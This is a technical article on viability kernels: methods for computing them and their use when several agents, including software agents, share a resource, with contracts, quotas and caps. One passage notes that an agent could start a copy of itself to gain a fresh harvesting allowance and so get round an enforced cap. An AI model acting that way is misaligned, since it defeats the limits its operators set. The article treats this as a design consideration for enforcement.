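One of their tests also shows the grid's error. They raised the lower of the two growth rates available to governments to find the rate at which permanent restraint stops working. Algebra gives a rate of about 2.95 per cent, but the grid gave about 2.8 per cent. Between those rates, the program missed states that governments could keep within the limits.

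Saint-Pierre's algorithm usually produces a kernel that is too large, as it does for the lake, but this example shows that a computed kernel can also leave out viable states. According to Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, a kernel computed on a finite grid may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation for discrete-time systems. Such a kernel cannot certify safety without a separate bound on its error.

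### Grid methods that err inward

Liniger and Lygeros needed a reliable kernel for miniature race cars, which leave the track if they enter a bend too fast. They treated the rounding error as an opponent that can shift the car's state by up to Lr after each move. Here r is the radius of a grid cell, and L limits how much the dynamics can magnify a difference between two states. The program keeps a grid point only if the car has a suitable action for every such shift.

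If the lake is modelled in rounds on a grid of whole units, each cell extends half a unit either side of its grid point. Doubling turns an error of half a unit into one of a whole unit, so the opponent can remove 1 unit of fish after each round. The smallest stock that survives is 41. The certificate then covers the whole cell from 40.5 to 41.5, since even 40.5 can grow to 41. Covering the whole cell matters because a real system is rarely exactly on a grid point.

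The race-car model has four state variables: two for position, one for heading, and one for which of 129 combinations of speed and turning the car is using. Liniger and Lygeros computed kernels on a computer with a four-core processor and 16 GB of memory:

| Method | Grid points | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Saint-Pierre's algorithm | 65.5 million | 5 hours |
| Saint-Pierre's algorithm | 157 million | 12 hours |
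| Version with an opponent | 65.5 million | 44 hours |
| Version with an opponent | 157 million | 110 hours |

The kernel is computed before the race. During the race, it saves time because the planner can discard paths as soon as they leave the kernel. The median time to plan a move fell from 44 milliseconds to about 1. In simulations of 10,000 time steps, the cars still left the permitted track area on one step with the coarser inner kernel and six with the finer one, compared with ten without a kernel. The remaining violations probably occurred because the planner's kernel was computed from a simplified model of the car.

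*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) certifies boxes of states instead of single points. Its program keeps a box only if one action sends every state in it into the remaining set. If the program cannot find such an action, it splits the box in two and tries again, down to a minimum width.

Suppose the remaining set contains lake stocks from 38 to 100. A harvest of 20 turns the box [38, 42] into [36, 44], which lies partly outside the set. Splitting the box at 40 produces [40, 42], which passes because it becomes [40, 44], and [38, 40], which fails because it becomes [36, 40].

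A second loop collects boxes from which every action leads out of the limits or into boxes already known to be outside the kernel. Each state is then certainly viable, certainly not viable, or undecided. Smaller boxes leave fewer states undecided but take longer to compute. For a vehicle keeping to its lane, with two state variables, the inner approximation took 0.22 to 3.81 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics processor. For an object steering through a turbulent flow, also with two variables, it took 80 seconds with up to 1,024 divisions per side and 34 minutes with up to 4,096.

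The method applies to discrete-time systems whose dynamics combine a smooth formula with a neural network. In the vehicle example, the network was trained to approximate a standard steering model. The certificate therefore covers the network's predictions and doesn't account for any difference between them and the vehicle's actual behavior.

### Drawing the boundary with a classifier

A kernel made of millions of grid points is hard to store and search. *Approximating Viability Kernels With Support Vector Machines* (Deffuant, Chapel and Martin, 2007) replaces the list of points with a formula for the kernel's boundary. A *support vector machine* is a learning method that draws a boundary between two groups of labelled examples. After each pass of the deletion loop, the paper's algorithm trains one to separate the surviving points from the rest, and the region on the surviving side becomes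 the set for the next pass.

Chapel and Deffuant (2006), in *SVM Viability Controller Active Learning*, tested the method on a population x that must stay between a and b. The population grows at a rate y, so x′ = xy, and the manager can change y by at most c per unit of time. If y is positive, the manager must bring it down to zero before the population reaches b. During the fastest possible slowdown, the logarithm of the population rises by y²/(2c). The same reasoning applies to a shrinking population, so the exact kernel consists of the states with

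−√(2c ln(x/a)) ≤ y ≤ √(2c ln(b/x))

On a grid of 2,601 points, the classifier came close to this shape. Chapel and Deffuant then trained it only on points near the current boundary, since the others were unlikely to change sides. They got a very similar result with at most 234 points. For a version with four state variables, they used at most 51,370 of 194,481 grid points.

Because the boundary is now a formula, a program can search for a good action by following the formula's slope instead of trying every action. This helps when there are many control variables, though the grid still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

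The method works on much the same systems as Saint-Pierre's algorithm. Deffuant, Chapel and Martin proved that it converges to the true kernel as the grid becomes finer, if the classifier meets certain conditions. To meet these conditions, the program keeps points whose successors come close to the current set, and it can also move the learned boundary slightly outward. On any finite grid, the result can therefore include nonviable states, and the learned boundary may also exclude viable ones. An operator would have to check the result by another method before using it as a certificate.

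### The Hamilton–Jacobi method

The deletion loop records whether a state can stay within the limits, and *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* also records by what margin. It starts with a function l(x) that measures the margin to the nearest limit and is positive inside the constraint set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the lake's lower limit, l(x) = x − 20.

The value of a state is the best achievable worst margin:

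V(x) = sup over policies of [ inf over t ≥ 0 of l(x(t)) ]

Each policy has a smallest margin along its path from x, and V(x) is the supremum of these smallest margins over all policies. If x is in the kernel, some path never has a negative margin, so V(x) ≥ 0. If V(x) ≥ 0 and some policy achieves this value, its path never breaks a limit, so x is in the kernel. Such a policy exists under the usual conditions, which include a closed constraint set and a convex set of available velocities. The kernel is then the region where V is non-negative.

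For systems that run in rounds, the value satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

because the worst margin occurs either now or later. A program can start with V = l and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. After n passes, the states with non-negative values are exactly those that the deletion loop would have kept.

In continuous time, let V(x, τ) be the best worst margin over the next τ units of time. It satisfies a *variational inequality*, so called because at each point one of two conditions holds with equality and the other as an inequality:

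min{ l(x) − V(x, τ), −∂V/∂τ + max over u of ∇V · f(x, u) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x)

The first term cannot be negative, since the worst margin is never better than the present one. If it is zero, the worst margin on the best path occurs now. If it is positive, the worst margin comes later and the second term must be zero, so under the best action the value stays constant along the path as the remaining time runs down. V never rises as τ grows, and the kernel is the region where its limit is non-negative.

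For the continuous-time lake, the agents can hold any stock of 40 or more steady, so its value is simply x − 20. Below 40 the stock must shrink, and as long as fish remain,

V(x, τ) = 20 − (40 − x)e^(τ/2)

The smallest stock with a non-negative value is 40 − 20e^(−τ/2), which is 32.6 for τ = 2 and 39.87 for τ = 10. It stays below its limit of 40 for every finite τ, so an exact solution over a finite time gives an outer approximation of the kernel.

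The solution also becomes very steep just below 40, where its value falls below zero, while at 40 it stays at 20. Value functions often have such cliffs or kinks, where the gradient ∇V does not exist. Mathematicians therefore use *viscosity solutions*, a broader notion of solution that does not require a gradient everywhere. Dropping the time derivative gives an equation for the infinite-horizon value, but it can have several solutions. *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies* (2025) adds a penalty to the value function of a production model, which makes that function the only solution of its equation within a suitable class.

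The Hamilton–Jacobi method works for many nonlinear systems, including those with an adversary. But software usually solves the equation on a grid and, as Tabbara and colleagues point out, generally doesn't account for the resulting errors, so the result isn't guaranteed to be either an inner or an outer approximation. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) describes a solver that updates only some of the grid's states at each step. It adds a buffer because interpolation between grid points would otherwise rule out strict guarantees where the grid is coarse or the value function is steep.

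Tabbara and colleagues instead compute bounds on the value, for systems that run in rounds. For each grid cell and action, they enclose all possible next states in a box, using a limit on how far apart the dynamics can push nearby states. This gives a lower bound on the value of every state in the cell, and if that bound is positive, the whole cell is safe. When there are finitely many actions, they also get an upper bound, and if it is negative, the whole cell is doomed. Their program then splits the undecided cells. They tested it on five systems with up to five state variables.

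### Polytopes and polynomials

A program does not need a grid if the dynamics are linear and the limits are linear inequalities. The set that remains after each deletion pass is then a *polytope* (a shape with flat faces) or a union of several, which the program can compute exactly. If the program stops early, the result may still include states outside the kernel, but *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) describes a version that works from the inside out, in which every polytope is a viability domain and therefore a valid certificate.

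The number of corners can grow quickly with each pass. Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014), in *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems*, avoid this by testing individual states. They start from a known viable state, pick a random direction, and use bisection to find the furthest state along it from which they can find a safe sequence of actions. After repeating this in many directions, they join the points into a polytope. In a linear system with convex limits, the average of two safe paths is also safe, so every state between the points is viable too. They used the method on an aircraft model with twelve state variables. It gives an inner approximation for a finite horizon only, so it doesn't guarantee safety after that horizon.

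When the dynamics and limits are described by polynomials, *sum-of-squares* methods search for a polynomial whose non-negative region is a viability domain. This requires certain other polynomials never to be negative, which is hard to check directly, but writing each one as a sum of squares proves it. For example, x² − 4x + 5 is never negative because it equals (x − 2)² + 1. Software can search for such expressions efficiently when the polynomials have a low degree. However, a low degree also limits the shapes the region can take, so the certified region may be much smaller than the kernel.

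The direction of error depends on the formulation. One scalable version uses *occupation measures*, which record how long paths spend in each region. Kaynama and colleagues note that it can only overestimate the kernel and so cannot certify safety. *Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming* (2025) shows how to reverse the error in a related problem, finding the states from which a system can reach a target without breaking its limits. The method computes an outer approximation of the states that fail, so every state outside it must succeed.

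Systems that are not polynomial need an approximation first. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) replaces the true dynamics with a Taylor polynomial and certifies the result only at selected moments. Tests found no violations, but the certificate does not cover the polynomial's approximation error or the times between those moments. Covering the approximation error would require bounding it and treating it as a disturbance that the policy must withstand.

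## What changes when several agents act on the same resource?

The five-agent lake has the kernel [40, 100] only if all five agents follow one joint policy. In practice, an operator may control only some of the agents, while the rest work for other users, follow other instructions or malfunction. A claim that some policy keeps the system within its limits must therefore specify which agents follow that policy and what the others may do.

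### Three kernels

Let u stand for the actions of the agents that the operator controls and v for the actions of the others. The dynamics become

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), v(t))

Each agent has a set of permitted actions, meaning everything that it is able to do, whether or not the operator would like it. The single viability kernel now splits into three:

| Kernel | A state belongs to it if the limits hold forever under |
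|---|---|
| Cooperative kernel | at least one joint policy for all the agents |
| Guaranteed viability kernel | at least one policy for the controlled agents, whatever permitted actions the others take |
| Invariance kernel | every permitted policy of every agent |

The invariance kernel lies inside the guaranteed kernel, which lies inside the cooperative kernel. From a state in the invariance kernel, the limits hold whatever the agents do, so any policy for the controlled agents works and the state is also in the guaranteed kernel. From a state in the guaranteed kernel, the controlled agents have a policy that keeps the limits under all permitted behaviour by the others. Combining that policy with any permitted behaviour gives a joint policy that keeps the limits, so the state is also in the cooperative kernel.

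Aubin's *Qualitative Differential Games* (1988) draws similar distinctions for a game between two players, Xavier and Yves. The game is *playable* if, from every state its rules allow, some pair of choices keeps it within the rules. It has the *winability* property if every pair does. Between these extremes, Xavier may have a response to each choice Yves might make, or a single choice that works whatever Yves does. *Differential Games*, a chapter of Aubin's *Viability Theory*, shows that under standard conditions any closed set of allowed states contains a largest playable set, called the cooperative kernel, and a largest set with the winability property, called the invariance kernel.

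### Uncooperative agents in the lake

Suppose that k of the five agents are uncooperative. Software stops each of them from taking more than 10 units a round, and they may take any amount from 4 to 10. The remaining agents follow the operator's policy. They do best to take exactly 4 units each, and the worst that the uncooperative agents can do is to take 10 each, so the total harvest is

4(5 − k) + 10k = 20 + 6k

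Against this harvest the stock repeats itself when x = 2(x − 20 − 6k), which gives

x = 40 + 12k

As in the cooperative case, any shortfall below this level doubles every round, so the guaranteed viability kernel is [40 + 12k, 100]. If k is 0, this is the cooperative kernel. If k is 5, the operator controls none of the agents, and this is the invariance kernel, which contains only a full lake.

A stock of 45, for example, is viable if everyone cooperates but not if one agent may take 10 units. If it does, the stock falls to 38 in one round, which is not viable even with full cooperation from then on.

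With a cap of c units instead of 10, the lower bound is 40 + 2k(c − 4):

| Uncooperative agents | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 11 | Cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 72 |
| 2 | 44 | 64 | 68 | Empty |
| 3 | 46 | 76 | 82 | Empty |
| 4 | 48 | 88 | 96 | Empty |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | Empty | Empty |

The kernel can vanish abruptly. Five uncooperative agents with a cap of 10 can never ruin a full lake, but with a cap of 11 the formula gives a bound of 110, more than the lake can hold. The agents can then reduce the stock from 100 to 90, 70 and 30, and in the fourth round there are too few fish for each of them to take 11.

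An enforced cap can make more stock levels safe than an assumption about motives. If the operator trusts four of the agents and caps the fifth at 10 units, stocks of 52 and above are safe, but capping all five at 5 units makes stocks of 50 and above safe without trusting any of them. Without any cap, one untrustworthy agent leaves the kernel empty, because it can take every fish in the lake in a single round. A cap is also easier to check, because the operator can inspect and test the software that enforces it but has to judge an agent's motives mostly from its past behavior.

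Caps can rule out catches that would be safe. A cap of 5, for example, limits the total catch to 25 units a round, half of what a full lake can sustain. The cap also has to cover everything an agent sets in motion. If an agent could start a copy of itself with a fresh allowance of 10 units, its real cap would be 20, and the smallest safe stock with one such agent would rise from 52 to 72.

### Who moves first

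The guaranteed kernel can also depend on whether the controlled agents see what the others do before they choose their own actions. A very small game shows this:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) − v(t)

Here u and v are each either +1 or −1, and the only state within the limits is x = 0. If the controlled agent sees v before choosing u, it can keep x at 0 forever by setting u = v. If it has to choose u first, the other agent can pick the opposite sign, and x jumps to 2 or −2. The kernel is {0} in the first case and empty in the second, even though the dynamics, limits and permitted actions are the same.

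Game theorists therefore distinguish two versions of the guaranteed kernel. The *discriminating kernel* is the largest set D within the limits such that, for every state x in D,

for every v there is a u with f(x, u, v) in D.

The *leadership kernel* is the largest set D within the limits such that, for every state x in D,

there is a u such that, for every v, f(x, u, v) is in D.

The leadership kernel is never larger than the discriminating kernel, because a choice that works against every action the other agents might take also works against each action individually. The leadership kernel is the right one to use when agents act at the same time. In the token-budget incidents, several sub-agents checked the same balance at once, and none of them could see what the others were about to spend.

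In the lake, the order of moves doesn't affect the kernel, because taking 4 units each is the safest choice for the controlled agents whatever the others take. The order does affect how much they can safely take. With two uncooperative agents and a stock of 80, the three controlled agents can safely take at most 28 units between them if they must choose first. If they choose second and see that the other two have taken only 4 units each, they can take up to 40.

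*Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) adapts the deletion loop to differential games in which one player, Ursule, tries to drive the system into a forbidden region and the other, Victor, tries to keep it out. In a game played in rounds, the loop deletes a state if Ursule has an action that takes the system out of the remaining set however Victor replies. The paper proves that the states that survive every pass are exactly those from which Victor can win if he sees Ursule's current move.

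For continuous time they delete whole balls of states. Take a boundary point where Ursule can push the system outward at speed α despite Victor's best reply. No state within a distance of

α/(M + l)

of that point can be safe, where M is again the greatest speed and l the limit on changes in velocity. The method needs no calculation of paths, but it can be slow. In the continuous-time lake with two uncooperative agents, the true lower bound is 64. At a stock of 20, the uncooperative agents can make it shrink at a rate of 22, M is 40 and l is 1/2, so the first pass deletes stocks only up to about 20.5. Each pass closes 1/81 of the remaining gap. Cardaliaguet and colleagues also give a version with short time steps, similar to Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm. At every step length its result is an outer approximation.

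Continuous time also weakens the advantage of moving second. In the small game, an agent that commits first can still keep x at 0 or 2 by playing +1 at 0 and −1 at 2. If rounds were ten times shorter and steps ten times smaller, the agent could keep x between 0 and 0.2. In the limit, it can keep x as close to 0 as it likes by pushing back against each drift.

Hochart (2019), in *Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games*, gives the general condition. Let p be a vector that points straight out of the set D at the state x. A player who sees the other's move can keep the system arbitrarily close to D if

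max over v of [ min over u of f(x, u, v) · p ] ≤ 0

for every such x and p. For a player who cannot see it, the order is reversed:

min over u of [ max over v of f(x, u, v) · p ] ≤ 0

This is Nagumo's condition with an opponent added. The second expression is never smaller than the first, so the condition on it is harder to satisfy. When the two are always equal, *Isaacs' condition* holds and the order of moves does not matter. They are equal, for example, whenever the velocity is the sum of a term that depends on u and a term that depends on v, as in the small game and the lake.

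Knowledge of the other side's future behaviour can matter too. *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) describes a game in which Victor has to keep a moving point inside a strip. Victor has more influence on the point early on, and Ursula has more later. She can then force the point out from anywhere in the strip by choosing which way to push based on where it is, so the discriminating kernel is empty.

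But suppose Ursula has to fix her whole rule at the start, and her push must vary continuously with the point's position. Every such rule leaves at least one position from which Victor can stay in the strip forever. From some starting points he can reach any position while he still has the advantage, but he needs to know her rule in advance to know which one to aim for. Agents that can read one another's programs may therefore be safe in states where agents that see only past and present actions are not.

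### Why agents may leave the kernel

A guaranteed kernel is computed for the worst-case behavior of the uncontrolled agents, and a cooperative kernel for the best case. Neither calculation includes payoffs, so neither kernel can be used to predict what agents will do when they pursue their own interests.

If one agent takes 5 units instead of 4 at a stock of 40, the stock falls to 38 by the next round, which is enough to supply every agent for only four more rounds. Over those five rounds, that agent receives 21 units instead of 20. If its task ends by then, it loses nothing by taking the extra unit.

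Agents with longer tasks also gain little from holding back. A unit left in the water doubles by the next round, but if the five agents share the 2 units equally, the one that held back receives 0.4. Its share would exceed the original unit only after three rounds, when the unit had grown to 8, and any of the others could take it sooner.

Doyen, Cissé and colleagues (2023), in *Tragedy of Open Ecosystems*, calculate what rational agents do in this position when they fish several interacting species. Their agents are identical, value the logarithm of each catch and discount the future. The calculation compares the plan that maximises the agents' combined welfare with a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. In both cases the agents together catch a fixed share of each species every round:

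share caught = A·g / (A·g + m)

Here A is the number of agents deciding separately, g is the weight they put on catching that species, and m is the discounted value to an agent of leaving it in the water. Setting A = 1 gives the cooperative plan. In an example with three species, cooperating agents catch 5.45, 3.91 and 3.52 per cent of the stocks, while three competing agents catch 14.79, 10.88 and 9.87 per cent. As more agents compete, the share caught approaches 100 per cent and every species dies out.

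The formula can be applied to a single stock that doubles after each harvest, like the lake but without its upper limit or the agents' minimum needs. Let ρ be the discount factor, so that a benefit next round counts for ρ times as much as the same benefit now. Then m = g·ρ/(1 − ρ), and the stock shrinks if the agents catch more than half of it, which happens when

ρ < A/(A + 1)

The more agents compete for the stock, the more patient each must be to avoid running it down. A sole owner runs it down only if ρ is below 1/2, but five competing agents do so if ρ is below 5/6, and a hundred if it is below about 0.99.

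With only a few agents, cooperation does not help every species. Doyen and colleagues give an example in which competition brings some gains, and they relate it to *mesopredator release*, where the loss of top predators lets smaller predators multiply. They prove that a weighted index of all the stocks is always at least as high under cooperation as under competition. Each species' weight reflects its contribution to future catches, even if nobody sells that species. However, a viability limit may set a minimum for one species, and a high index does not guarantee that the species meets it.

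*Cooperative* also has two meanings here. Economists usually mean that agents maximise their combined payoff, whereas a cooperative kernel requires only a joint policy that stays within the limits. These aims can conflict. For example, the group with the largest catch over twelve rounds emptied the lake.

### Coalitions and outsiders

Doyen and Pereau (2009), in *Sustainable coalitions in the commons*, include the agents' incentives in the kernel. The resource grows after each harvest, as in the lake example, and each of n agents catches a share of it. All agents sell at the same price, p, but agent i pays its own cost, cᵢ, per unit of effort and breaks even when the stock is cᵢ/p. Agent 1 has the lowest cost, so it can still fish at a profit when the stock is too low for the others to do so.

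Some agents form a coalition that must make a joint profit in every round. The outsiders may do anything that does not lose them money in the current round, including destroying the stock. A coalition's kernel is thus a guaranteed kernel in which this no-loss condition, rather than a cap, limits the outsiders.

Suppose there are three agents who break even at stocks of 10, 30 and 60. The theorem of Doyen and Pereau then gives these kernels:

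| Coalition | Stocks from which it can guarantee a profit |
|---|---|
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 | Above 10 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | Between 10 and 60 |
| Agent 1, alone or with agent 3 | Between 10 and 30 |
| Any coalition without agent 1 | None |

The safe range for the stock has an upper limit whenever an agent remains outside the group. If agents 1 and 2 let the stock reach 60, agent 3 can fish without making a loss, and nothing in the model stops it from taking everything that is left. Agents 1 and 2 must therefore keep the stock below 60. If the stock is 50 and doubles after each harvest, they must take more than 20 units to keep it below 60, and less than 45 to keep it above 10, where agent 1 no longer makes a profit.

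A coalition without agent 1 cannot use this strategy, because any stock that is profitable for its members is also profitable for agent 1, which can wipe it out. Agent 3 adds nothing to a coalition with agent 1 unless agent 2 also joins, because agent 2 could otherwise destroy any stock of 30 or more.

Doyen and Pereau measure how much each agent contributes to safety with the *Shapley value*, which averages the difference an agent makes over all the orders in which a coalition could form. At stocks between 10 and 30, agent 1 gets all the credit. Between 30 and 60, agents 1 and 2 get half each, and above 60 all three get a third. Larger stocks therefore need larger coalitions. The measure concerns only whether a coalition can keep its profit positive, not whether an agent would earn more by joining.

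They also prove that a steady state in which each agent maximises its own profit, if one exists with a positive stock, lies inside the kernel of the full coalition. Selfish behaviour therefore does not always take the system out of the cooperative kernel. However, this kernel requires only that the group as a whole make some profit, and requiring a minimum catch for every agent could exclude the same steady state.

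These guarantees fail if an outsider is willing to fish at a loss. A subsidised fleet might do this, and so might a software agent that keeps retrying although it gains nothing. An enforced cap would still limit the damage such an agent could do in each round.

### Changing the game

One response to bad incentives is to change the payoffs. Rouillon (2010), in *Optimal decentralized management of a natural resource*, constructs an economic mechanism that makes the optimal consumption path a Nash equilibrium. The mechanism is set in the single-stock fishing model that Doyen and colleagues extended to many species. An optimal path can still leave the kernel, since an impatient sole owner with ρ below 1/2 runs down a doubling stock even without competition.

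Another response is to limit how much agents take from the resource. In *Sustainable groundwater management with tradable permits*, Pereau, Mouysset and Doyen (2015) study farmers who draw on one aquifer and hold tradable individual permits. They derive the viability kernel for a manager who must satisfy constraints on food security and individual profits.

Aubin suggested letting the players compete, but only over actions in the regulation map. At a stock of 60, the map allows a total harvest of 20 to 40 units. The five agents could bid or bargain for the 20 units beyond their basic needs, and whatever they agreed on, the next stock would be at least 40. Unless the operator divides the limit among the agents beforehand, someone would still have to enforce the joint limit, because how much one agent can safely take depends on what the others take.

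## Can each agent be certified separately?

An operator who controls every agent can compute one kernel for the whole system, but often no such operator exists. Agents that share a resource may belong to different companies, which may not want to reveal how their agents work or how they expect the resource to behave. Agents also join and leave, and recomputing the kernel each time would be slow. It would be easier if each owner could certify its own agent and the group could combine the certificates.

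Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, and that no list of approved agents can determine which pairs are safe. Certificates can be combined only if each one specifies what it requires of the other agents and those agents meet the requirements. Even then, certificates can conflict if owners disagree about how the resource behaves.

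### Two views of one lake

*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* studies people who share a resource and agree on its limits, but not on how it behaves. They do not have to show one another their models, only a trusted third party. The paper's example is the lake that receives phosphorus from nearby farms. Its state has two variables, the rate L at which phosphorus enters the lake and the concentration P in the water:

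L′ = u, with u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

P′ = −bP + L + r·P^q / (m^q + P^q)

The action u is the rate at which farmers change the phosphorus input L. They cannot change L instantly, so it is part of the state. The lake loses phosphorus through outflow and sedimentation at a rate set by b. The last term is the rate at which phosphorus returns to the water from the sediment. This rate never exceeds r, reaches half of r when the phosphorus concentration P equals m, and rises more abruptly when q is large. The limits are L ≥ L_min, so that farming can continue, and P ≤ P_max, so that algae do not take over.

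The viability kernel has a curved edge where only the fastest possible cut, u = u_min, keeps the lake within its limits. The overfishing edge of the fishery's kernel likewise requires the fastest possible cut.

Suppose a mayor and a farmers' union representative derive different values of b and r from the same measurements. If one of them predicted a faster rise in phosphorus at every concentration, the group could adopt that person's kernel, which would work under both models. But in the paper's example, neither kernel contains the other. The obvious compromise is the intersection of the two kernels, the set of states that both people consider viable.

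The intersection need not be viable. The proof uses a state A that lies on the curved edge of the mayor's kernel and inside the representative's:

1. Under the mayor's model, only the fastest cut keeps the lake viable from A.
2. That cut moves the lake along the edge of the mayor's kernel.
3. This part of the edge leads out of the representative's kernel, and so out of the intersection.
4. Any other action takes the lake out of the mayor's kernel, and so also out of the intersection.

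If the mayor's model is correct, the lake is still safe when it leaves the intersection. But the representative now considers it doomed, and the two no longer have a plan both can accept.

### Why a shared action is not enough

The mayor and the representative share a permitted action at every state in the intersection. On the mayor's edge, the mayor permits only the fastest cut, while the representative permits any action. On the representative's edge, the roles are reversed. But each regulation map shows only which actions keep the lake in that person's kernel. At A, the fastest cut keeps the lake in the mayor's kernel but not in the intersection.

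The same problem arises for a resource with only two healthy states, A and B. Suppose the only possible action is to wait. The mayor believes the resource will move from A to B and stay there. The representative believes it will stay at A, but would collapse from B. The mayor's kernel contains A and B, and the representative's contains only A. Both kernels permit waiting at A, but the mayor expects this to lead to B, from which the representative expects collapse.

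*Collective management* therefore sets a stricter standard, a *consensus solution*. This is a set of states that is viable under every member's model and where each state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set under all the models. Members can then agree on an action even though they expect different results. When their predictions diverge too far for them to agree on the next action, they can measure the true state and continue from there.

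### One model that covers all the others

To find a consensus solution, the paper treats the members' disagreement as a disturbance. It builds an *embedding model*, x′ = f(x, u, v), where v is a disturbance that nobody controls. For every member i, state x and action u, some permitted value of v must reproduce that member's prediction:

f(x, u, v) = fᵢ(x, u)

For the phosphorus lake, v can be the pair (b, r), with each parameter ranging from the lowest to the highest value that any member believes.

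If the guaranteed viability kernel of the embedding model is not empty, it is a consensus solution. When the group follows this kernel's regulation map and one member's model is correct, some choice of v matches that model at each moment, so the lake's path is also a path of the embedding model and stays in the kernel. The same regulation map works whichever member's model is correct, so all members can accept the same actions.

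Under mild conditions, one can build an embedding model by taking any member's model and adding a disturbance as large as the greatest difference between it and the others. A tighter embedding is better, because a larger disturbance may shrink the guaranteed kernel and never enlarges it.

The method can exclude states that would be safe under every member's model, partly because the ranges can include combinations of values that no member believes. If one member believes b is 2.1 and r is 80, and another believes b is 2.2 and r is 100, the ranges also include a lake with b at 2.1 and r at 100. That lake loses phosphorus slowly and recycles it quickly, so it is harder to protect than either member expects. The disturbance can also switch between models over time. In the two-state example, it can follow the mayor's model at A and the representative's at B, which leads to collapse. The guaranteed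 kernel is then empty, although the resource would survive if either person were right throughout.

The paper applies the method to Lake Bourget, the largest lake entirely within France, with a hypothetical committee of four members. One uses parameter values calibrated to the lake, two allow a range for one parameter each, and the fourth uses a different formula for recycling. They agree that farms must be able to release at least 25 tonnes of phosphorus a year. The program approximates the guaranteed kernel on a grid with 1,000 points per axis:

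| Highest permitted concentration (µg per litre) | Uncertain quantities | Computing time | Guaranteed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.76 | 4 | 16 minutes | Not empty |
| 15 | 4 | 21 minutes | Not empty |
| 15 | 5 | 119 minutes | Empty |

The fifth uncertain quantity, m, could vary only between 26 and 27 in the program. Under the stricter limit, this small extra disagreement left the committee without a common plan.

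The members still have to agree on the state variables, the limits and the available actions, and they have to act together. *Viability Analysis of Multi-fishery* (Sanogo, Ben Miled and Raissi, 2012) models fleets that each need a minimum income from the same fish stock. *Collective management* points out that the intersection of two fleets' kernels is viable in that model only if both fleets change their fishing effort at the same time when necessary.

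### Dividing the harvest into quotas

The five agents in the fishing example all know how the fish stock grows, but their certificates can still conflict. At a stock of 60, they may harvest at most 40 units in total. If each agent assumes that the other four will take 4 units each, it concludes that it may take 40 − 16 = 24. Each calculation is correct under its assumption, but if all five agents act on their calculations, they ask for 120 units, twice the amount of fish in the lake.

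Quotas remove the conflict. Suppose that each agent may take at most

(x − 20)/5

units at a stock of x. Together they then take at most x − 20, which is the upper limit in the regulation map. The quota is 8 units at a stock of 60, and it is never below 4 in the kernel, so every agent can meet its need. An owner can certify its agent by showing that it never exceeds its quota, without knowing anything about the other agents except that they have quotas too.

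Equal quotas also forbid some safe allocations. At a stock of 60, one agent could safely take 24 units if the other four took only 4 each, but its quota limits it to 8. Quotas must be safe even when everyone uses them in full, so an agent cannot use what the others leave. Equal quotas permit 5!/5⁵, or about 4 per cent, of the safe combinations of five catches. Unequal quotas could suit agents with different needs better, but no other fixed division permits a larger share of the safe combinations.

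An operator could go further and divide the stock itself. Suppose each agent had a separate pond in which the fish doubled after each harvest, up to 20 units. Each agent would be safe with at least 8 units in its own pond, whatever the others did. But with 20 units in each of four ponds and 7 in the fifth, the fifth agent would be doomed, although a shared stock of 87 would be viable. *Synthesis of separable controlled invariant sets for modular local control design* (2015) takes a related approach to linked linear systems. It first computes a safe set for each part that allows for the influence of the others, so engineers can design each part's controller separately.

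### Assume–guarantee contracts

Quotas are a simple case of an *assume–guarantee contract*. Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023), in *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*, give the general form. Agent i's contract has an assumption Wᵢ, the set of influences from other agents that it must be able to withstand, and a guarantee Yᵢ, the range within which its own influence on others will stay. The agent satisfies the contract if it stays within its limits and keeps its guarantee whenever the others' influence stays in Wᵢ. The contracts fit together if, for every agent i,

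the product of the sets Yⱼ, over all agents j that influence i, lies inside Wᵢ.

The contracts are compatible if each agent can withstand anything the other agents may do under their guarantees. If the contracts are compatible and every agent satisfies its own, the whole system is safe.

The conflicting certificates at a stock of 60 fail this test. Each agent assumes that the others will take at most 16 units in total but guarantees only to take at most 24 itself, so the other four could take 96. With equal quotas, each agent assumes that the others will take at most 32 units in total, and the other four each guarantee to take at most 8, which adds up to 32.

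Each agent's guarantee depends on the others keeping theirs, but this reasoning is not circular for systems that run in rounds, as Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2018) show in *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. If every agent starts a round in its safe set, every influence is within the assumed bounds, so every agent also starts the next round in its safe set. The same step then applies to each later round.

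The argument can fail in continuous time, where there is no next round. Suppose two agents start at 0 and move according to x′ = √y and y′ = √x. Each stays at 0 as long as the other does. But x = y = t²/4 also satisfies both equations, so the agents can leave 0 together. Tan and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring that a small change in state never cause a disproportionately large change in velocity. The square root violates this requirement at 0, where its slope is infinite.

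### Agents that join and leave

In some systems, a new agent can join without affecting the existing certificates. In *Invariance is Compositional for Continuous-time Systems*, Cherkaoui Dekkaki, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) consider a network in which each unit has its own state, safe set and fixed policy. They prove, under mild conditions, that the network stays within the combined safe sets if and only if each unit stays within its own set whenever its neighbours stay within theirs. A failed local check therefore shows that the proposed combination is unsafe, not just that the test was too cautious.

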